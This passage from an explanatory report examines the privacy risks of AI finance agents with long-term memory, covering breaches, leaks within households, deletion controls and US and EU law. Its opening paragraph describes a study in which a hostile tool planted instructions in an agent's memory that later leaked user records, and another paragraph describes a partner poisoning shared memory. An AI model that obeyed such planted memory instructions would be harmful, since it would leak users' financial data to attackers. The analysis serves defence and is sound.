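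Persistent memory also prolongs an attack that would otherwise end with the conversation. In another part of *Isolated but Exposed*, the victim used the hostile tool once, and it planted an instruction in long-term memory. After the victim opened a new chat, everyday questions on a related subject retrieved that instruction. Over the next 200 questions, the attacker obtained 76.5% of the records from the agent running GPT-5-mini, 34% on Dify and 29.5% on Coze. Removing the tool would have stopped the leak, since the records left through it, but an unsuspecting victim would have had no reason to do so.

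Microsoft advises users to look through their stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. This review catches a crude entry about a lender, but is less likely to catch one that reads like something the couple might have said.

### Stolen accounts and breached companies

Someone who can sign in as the user can read the stored history without any of these techniques. An intruder with one partner's password can open the list of memories or ask the assistant to summarise the family's debts. Encrypting the stored data doesn't prevent this, because the service decrypts it for whoever signs in. A passkey or a second sign-in code makes such access harder, and an assistant could ask users to verify their identity again before it shows financial memories, as banking apps often do before a payment.

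The read-only link still prevents the intruder from emptying the savings account, but the intruder can use the stored record to trick the family into sending the money. If that record includes the gym dispute, the couple might receive an email that gives the correct cancellation date, 3 August, offers to refund the $60 charges and asks for their card number.

Companies can lose data too, and several may hold parts of the same history: the bank, the aggregator, the AI company and any connected app. As an illustration, suppose each of four companies has a 1% chance of a serious breach every year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach in five years is:

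1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, or 18%

With two companies it would be just under 10%. The 1% is invented, and real breaches aren't independent if the companies use the same supplier. But a family's risk still depends on how many companies have copies as well as on how careful each one is.

A breach of a company's main database would expose many families at once, with their names attached, so no one would need to re-identify them. Families could replace their card numbers afterwards, but not their history of debt or illness. Short retention periods are the main protection against that kind of loss. Local storage removes the central target, but then a stolen or unlocked phone exposes the record.

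### People who never agreed to be in the record

The couple chose to use an agent, but the brother and the parents who lent them money did not. The daughter's record could begin with nursery fees and grow to include medical bills and school problems before she is old enough to object. The account holder can switch memory off or delete an entry, but the brother probably doesn't know that an entry about him exists.

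A household assistant could reveal less by storing debts and bills without names. For the car calculation, "private loan, $900 left at $300 a month" is as useful as "owes $900 to her parents, Ruth and Alan", and "childcare, $300 a month" is as useful as the name of the nursery. The couple would lose a little convenience, since the agent couldn't remind them which relative to pay.

The greater danger may be a leak between members of the same household. *PiSAs* measures how often an agent system shows one user information that only another user should see. It sets this rate at 100% by definition for a single agent shared by everyone, because the agent's memory doesn't separate one user's information from another's. In systems that did have such boundaries, a large share of the breaches involved facts that were appropriate for the task but reached the wrong person. In a family, the agent could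 reveal one partner's bonus in an answer to the other.

Most couples would not mind sharing an agent's memory, but it can harm someone whose partner controls their money, which is a common form of domestic abuse. A joint bank account already shows both partners the payments. A shared memory also holds the intentions behind them, which an agent designed to be helpful will explain. Suppose one partner has asked the agent how much a deposit on a small flat would cost. If the other later asks, "Is there anything we're saving for that I've forgotten?", an honest answer from the shared record would reveal the first partner's plan to leave.

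The controlling partner can also write to the record, which makes memory poisoning possible with a legitimate password. An entry such as "she agreed to repay the card from her wages" would look like an ordinary household decision and would shape later advice to both partners. Provenance helps here if the record shows which partner stated each fact and the agent doesn't treat one partner's claim as the other's consent.

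Separate records for each person, as in TrackMem, are a better starting point than a shared record. The agent could share facts about joint accounts and joint goals and keep the rest private unless the owner chooses otherwise. It would also have to avoid replies such as "I can't discuss that", which confirm that it is withholding something.

An agent can also reveal a secret through the result of a calculation. Suppose one partner has $1,500 in an account the other doesn't know about. Counting it, the couple need $4,500 more for the car instead of $6,000, and at $700 a month the wait falls from nine months to seven. If the agent tells the other partner "seven months", that partner can work out that the agent used a figure above $4,200 and no higher than $4,900, so somebody must have between $1,100 and $1,800 put aside. Answers to shared questions should therefore use only shared facts, even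 though this will sometimes make the plan worse. Leaving out a hidden debt, for example, could make it much too optimistic.

These risks become more urgent when a couple separates, because access that both partners once wanted can continue after one moves out. If a joint card still syncs, the partner who stayed can see which supermarket and petrol station the other now uses, and so roughly where they live. Old devices may also stay signed in. Jarin and colleagues warn that when several people share an account, the others may still be able to retrieve one person's earlier details after they have been deleted.

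Someone leaving an abusive partner would be safer with a new account on a device the partner has never used. They should be careful about changing the old account first, because a bank link that suddenly disconnects can alert the partner. Designers could help by letting either adult leave a shared household account without the other's approval. The agent should then stop sharing the departing adult's new data at once, and leave the date and reason for the departure out of any summary it gives the remaining partner.

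## Whether users can inspect, correct and delete the record

When a couple separates, one partner may want the agent's record of a loan from their parents deleted, while the other wants proof of the debt. Deleting the entry takes seconds, but by then several companies may hold copies of the same information, and the couple can't reach every copy.

### Where the loan is stored

Suppose the couple use ChatGPT with a linked checking account and are repaying the $900 they still owe the parents at $300 a month. The table draws on OpenAI's help pages about finances and memory, and on its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

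| Copy | What it may hold | What the couple can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $300 transfers to a private person | Nothing; the bank has to keep its records |
| Plaid | The same transfers | Disconnect the account; Plaid deletes that connection's data within 30 days |
| ChatGPT's synced account data | The same transfers, sorted into a category | Disconnect the account; OpenAI deletes the data within 30 days |
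| Chat history | "We still owe my parents $900", and any transfers ChatGPT quoted | Delete each chat, including archived ones |
| Financial memories | The balance and the monthly payment | Delete the entry from the Finances page |
| General memory | A mention in a saved memory or the memory summary | Remove it there as well |
| Saved files | A budget with a line for the loan | Delete the file separately from the chat |
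| Connected apps | Whatever ChatGPT sent them | Ask each app's provider |
| Training data | The chat, if the training setting was on | Turn the setting off, which protects only later training |
| Logs and backups | Temporary copies of deleted items | Wait |
| Legal holds | Chats that a court has ordered OpenAI to keep | Wait until the order ends |

US record-keeping rules require banks to keep account statements for five years, and the parents' bank has the matching deposits.

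Plaid keeps a separate connection for each app. If the couple also use a budgeting app, disconnecting ChatGPT leaves that app's access in place, and they have to remove it in the app or through Plaid's portal. Ehsan notes that Claude users can also revoke access through the portal. OpenAI warns that Plaid may retain some information where the law permits or requires it.

Several of these controls leave the most revealing copy of the information in place. Disconnecting the bank removes the transfers but not the couple's statement that they owe $900. OpenAI says that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it, and advises users to delete both. If the couple delete only the memory, ChatGPT may find the loan again in an old chat. Even if they delete both, the software could infer the loan again from the $300 leaving a linked account every month.

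The couple also have to find every copy first. ChatGPT lists financial memories on the Finances page and may cite the account data behind an answer. Anthropic advises Claude users to ask which transactions are behind a number. That helps with one answer, but a model's description of what it used can be incomplete, so a full list of stored entries is more reliable. Searching old chats for "loan" would miss a message that read "we'll have paid Mum and Dad back by Christmas".

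### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The two companies treat chats about money differently. This comparison is based on their pages about finances and chats, and on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which sets out the general terms for consumer accounts.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Account data after the user disconnects a bank | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days | Claude can no longer see it |
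| A chat the user deletes | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, with exceptions | Anthropic deletes it from back-end storage within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Training on chats in the finance feature | Follows the user's general setting | None |
| Training on chats about money elsewhere | Follows the user's general setting | Follows the user's privacy settings |
| Private chats | No training; OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | No training, even if the user has allowed it for other chats |

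Claude losing access to a bank account doesn't mean Anthropic has deleted the data. Anthropic's separate Help Center article on how it keeps data from Personal Finance is worth reading before linking an account.

Anthropic's rule on training better protects someone who never opens the settings page, but it depends on where the user types. If one partner mentions the loan in the Personal Finance hub, Anthropic won't train on that chat. But if they have allowed training and paste a bank statement into an ordinary chat, Anthropic may keep that chat in its training systems for up to five years. The stored chat would be de-identified, meaning it lacks the details that tie it to an account, but a relative could still recognise a chat about a $900 family loan and a pay cut in August.

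ChatGPT users can get similar protection by switching off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. This stops future training on their chats but, as OpenAI explains, doesn't delete saved chats.

Neither company can readily remove a chat from a finished model. Training adjusts billions of numbers using a huge amount of text, and no particular group of those numbers stores the details of the couple's loan. To be certain of removing the chat's influence, a company would have to retrain the model without it. Under its terms, Anthropic won't use a deleted chat to train future models, but the data remain in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way. The loan may have had no detectable effect on the model, but the couple can't check.

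The exceptions to the 30 days can last years. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. It keeps data associated with feedback for five years, so a user who clicks the thumbs-down button because Claude made a mistake about the loan may cause that conversation to be kept longer. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it has already de-identified and those it must keep for security or legal reasons.

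Deletion from backups is harder to assess. Companies usually let old backups expire on a schedule instead of editing them, and if they restore one, they have to repeat the deletions made since it was created. Anthropic promises deletion from "back-end storage systems" but doesn't mention backups separately. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

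### Conclusions that outlive the fact

Correcting the loan in one place may leave wrong conclusions elsewhere. Suppose the couple told the agent they owed $900. The agent calculated that they would finish the repayments in three months and could buy the car in seven, and it saved that date as part of a plan. The parents later show them a note for $2,700, which means that the repayments will take nine months and the couple must wait nine months for the car. If they correct only the amount owed, the plan may still contain the old date.

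The couple change the loan entry to $2,700. If the software stores the plan as a separate sentence, it has no record that the plan depended on the old balance. The agent could then state the correct debt but still give the wrong date in the same reply. After seven months the couple would have $13,900, which is $1,100 short.

A system can avoid this by recording which facts went into each conclusion. When a fact changes, it would:

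1. find every entry that used the fact, here the monthly surplus after the loan ends
2. find the entries that used those entries, such as the date for the car and a holiday planned around it
3. mark them all as out of date, and recalculate those that depend only on arithmetic
4. ask the couple about anything they have already decided

The fourth step matters because a decision is more than a calculation. If the couple have told a dealer they will be back in May, the agent should warn them that May is too early but leave the record of what they said unchanged. The method also needs a complete list of sources for each conclusion, which is hard to produce when a language model has summarized dozens of messages.

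Deletion is also difficult because a saved conclusion can reveal the fact behind it. With the original $900 loan, a saved plan might read "put aside $700 a month for three months, then $1,000". A reader could work out that a $300 monthly commitment ends after three months, for a total of $900. To remove the loan properly, the software has to delete or rewrite the plan too. It would then treat the $300 as a permanent expense and answer nine months instead of seven, so deleting the loan would protect the couple's privacy but give them worse advice.

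After a user deletes a fact, the software also has to avoid learning it again. An instruction such as "don't mention the loan from the parents" would itself keep a record of the loan. A rule to leave transfers to that payee uncategorised would reveal less, though it would still show that something about the payee is sensitive.

#### Testing whether a deletion worked

The evidence described earlier mostly concerns deletions that software makes automatically. Tao and colleagues, for example, found that models selected the wrong entries to delete most of the time. When a user requests a deletion, a test must check whether every copy is gone. Jarin and colleagues' method of planting unusual personal details would suit such a test.

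A tester could open several new accounts, mention an unusual debt in each, such as $917 owed to a great-aunt, and have the assistant build a budget around it. The tester would then try a different control in each account: deleting the chat, deleting the memory, disconnecting the bank, or all three. After 31 days, the tester would open new chats and ask about the debt directly, then ask for a list of monthly commitments and a new budget. The last two requests would reveal any conclusions the assistant had drawn from the debt and kept after the record of it was deleted. The tester would also make the same requests in accounts where the debt was never mentioned, to measure how often the assistant invents one.

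Such a test covers only what the assistant can retrieve. A copy in a backup or legal archive wouldn't affect the assistant's answers, so someone with access to the company's systems would have to look for it.

### When a court forbids deletion

For more than four months in 2025, OpenAI couldn't keep its promise to delete chats within 30 days. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for copyright infringement, and the news organisations in the case wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence.

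In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the plaintiffs' request that OpenAI be made to preserve all its logs. She asked OpenAI whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a blanket duty and pointed to privacy laws that require deletion. By 13 May, the company still hadn't said it would preserve those chats without an order. That day, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

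OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider the order, and he refused on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users might delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Some may have, but the order also applied to everyone who had deleted a chat about their debts.

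Lightcap (2025) wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order required OpenAI to keep data from the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and from most developers who used its models. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers whose contracts meant that OpenAI stored none of their data. The last exception supports the argument for storing less, since a court can't make a company preserve data it never stored.

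OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to web domains that the news organisations had listed.

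In an October 2025 update, Lightcap said the remaining archive holds data from April to September 2025. It probably starts in April because a chat deleted in mid-April would still have been within its 30-day period when Wang issued the order. Only a small, audited legal and security team can open the archive, and only to meet legal obligations. ChatGPT's bank link began in 2026, so the order never covered synced account data. But if the couple had mentioned the loan in an ordinary chat in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI might still have it.

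In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI lost an appeal to the district judge and complied after running the chats through a process meant to remove or mask personal information.

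OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls this an invasion of privacy. In Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a spokesperson for the newspaper replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI had anonymised the chats and a protective order restricted their use. The restrictions make misuse much less likely, but automatic masking detects names and account numbers more easily than distinctive family stories. Other companies face the same demands, and OpenAI points out that Anthropic was willing to hand over five million user conversations in another lawsuit.

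Litigation also gives companies a reason to delete less. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs, among other things, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Under US federal court rules, a judge can penalise a party that should expect a lawsuit and fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence. A company that deletes a chat for a customer's sake could later have to defend the deletion in court.

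Similar duties can apply to the couple. If they divorce and disagree about who owes the parents money, the chat about the loan may be evidence. The family court could penalize a partner who deletes it, so either partner should ask a lawyer before doing so.

### US privacy law

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main US law on the privacy of financial records. It requires financial institutions to tell customers how they share personal information, let them opt out of some of that sharing, and keep the data secure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most companies that aren't banks.

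The act defines a financial institution by what the company does. The FTC's security rule covers companies "significantly engaged" in financial activities, and its examples include credit counselling services and investment advisers. A shop counts if it issues its own credit card, but not if it only accepts other companies' cards. A budgeting company whose whole business is household finance would probably count.

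OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. Both offer a dedicated service that analyses a family's accounts, which resembles what a credit counsellor does. But finance is a small part of what either company does. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT isn't a fiduciary or a registered investment adviser, and Anthropic states that Personal Finance isn't designed to give investment advice. Those disclaimers shouldn't settle the matter, because the test is what the company does. It seems reasonable to argue that the act covers their finance features, but a court could rule either way.

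Even if the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act applies, it gives users no right to see, correct or delete what a company has stored. It could also remove rights they would have under state law. California lets residents see, correct and delete the personal information that businesses hold, but exempts information that is subject to the federal act. A company could therefore refuse a Californian's request to delete data on the grounds that the act covers its finance feature.

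California's deletion right is also narrower than its right of access. It covers information that the business collected from a person, but not inferences about them, which the access right includes. A Californian might be able to see the entry "probably repaying a family loan" without being able to make the company remove it.

Errors in a credit report are easier to correct. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute and must correct or delete information it can't verify. The user has to file the dispute with Experian because ChatGPT can't. A corrected report would reach ChatGPT with the next monthly update, but financial memories based on the old report would stay until the user deleted them. The parents' loan probably isn't in the report, because private lenders seldom report to credit bureaus.

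The FTC can also act against a company that breaks its promises. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. The FTC made the company delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed from them. This is the clearest US precedent for extending deletion to a trained model. But that case involved a broken promise, whereas Anthropic's terms tell users in advance that their data will remain in models it has already trained.

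#### The stalled rule on financial data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation law, gives consumers a right to their own financial data in electronic form. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule would have required banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies, to share 24 months of transactions with apps the customer had authorised. The largest had until April 2026 to comply.

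The rule also limited what apps could do with customers' data, which would have helped the couple most. An app could collect, use and keep data only as reasonably needed for the service the customer had asked for, and targeted advertising didn't count as part of that service. Permission would last a year at most. If the customer didn't renew it, the app would have to stop collecting data and, in most cases, stop keeping what it had. A finance app that the couple tried once and forgot would usually have lost their transactions automatically.

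None of this is in force, because a federal court in Kentucky suspended the compliance dates on 29 October 2025 until the CFPB finishes reconsidering the rule. The court found that the plaintiffs, who include a bank, were likely to win several of their claims, according to Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025). CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* confirms the suspension. In August 2026 the bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review, a step that normally comes shortly before publication for public comment, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). A final rule can come only after the public comment stage.

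The bureau also plans to lift the ban on banks charging other companies for access to customer data, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). If banks charged per request, an agent that rereads account data for each question would cost more to run, which would give companies a reason to store copies for longer.

Until a rule takes effect, contracts between banks, aggregators and AI companies largely determine access. Banks also set terms for their own customers, and Wells Fargo and Chase have introduced terms on AI. Era's *Is it safe to give AI your financial data?* presents these terms as a reason to connect through an aggregator, but Era sells such connections, so the bank's own terms are a better guide. Bank of America's warning about passwords, which Keverenge reports, is also relevant to customers' legal protection. Federal rules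 protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not if they gave someone else the means of access and hadn't told the bank to stop that person's transfers. If the couple gave an AI agent their password and it moved money, the bank could argue that they had authorised the transfer.

#### Government access

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional privacy interest in the records their bank keeps about them. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Under the act, a federal agency that wants someone's bank records generally needs the customer's consent, a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request. If it uses a subpoena, it usually has to notify the customer, who has 10 days to object, or 14 if the notice came by post. The act has exceptions and doesn't bind state or local police.

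The 1978 act covers banks, credit unions, card issuers and similar lenders. An AI company that stores a copy of the same transactions doesn't fit that list well, so the couple might not get the notice they would get if the agency requested the records from their bank. Investigators who want the content of stored messages usually obtain a warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. A warrant is harder to get than a subpoena, but the act was written for email providers, and it isn't obvious how it applies to a conversation with an AI agent or to a list of memories drawn from that conversation.

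An investigator who suspected the couple of hiding money with relatives would also learn more from the AI company's copy, because the chat gives the reason for the $300 transfers.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people stronger rights over a stored record. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. The bank links in ChatGPT and Claude are available only in the US, so GDPR currently matters more for ordinary chats and their memories, and for services that connect to European banks.

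Three rights in the GDPR would help a European couple. Under Article 15, they can get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Article 16 lets them correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data. Article 17 lets them have data erased in some cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. If it corrects or erases data, it must also tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That would include a connected app that had received the couple's loan balance.

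Conclusions can count as personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are personal data about the candidate. By the same reasoning, the entry "can afford the car in seven months" is personal data about the couple, and they could ask the company to correct it once they found that they owed $2,700. The court also held that a candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam. Likewise, the couple couldn't demand that the company change an accurate record of what they had once told the agent, though they might be able to have it erased.

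The right to erasure doesn't apply where a company needs the data for legal claims or has to keep it under EU or member-state law. A US court order doesn't by itself count as such a law, which may be why the October 2025 order in the New York Times case let OpenAI stop preserving European chats.

The parents also have these rights if they live in the EU and the record identifies them. To use them, they would have to know that the entry exists, and the company would have to work out that "my parents" in a customer's memory means them. Deleting the entry could also remove something the couple rely on. When a company gives someone a copy of their data, the GDPR requires it to protect other people's rights.

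The EU's 2015 payment services directive already contains a limit on bank data like the stalled American one. A company that reads someone's payment accounts on their behalf may use, access and store the data only for the service the person explicitly asked for. The European Commission's proposed regulation on financial data access, published in June 2023, would extend access to savings, mortgages, investments and some pensions and insurance. It would also require the institutions holding the data to give customers a dashboard where they could see every company with permission to read it and withdraw that permission. The dashboard would show the couple which apps can see their $300 transfers, but it wouldn't cover what they have told an agent about the loan.
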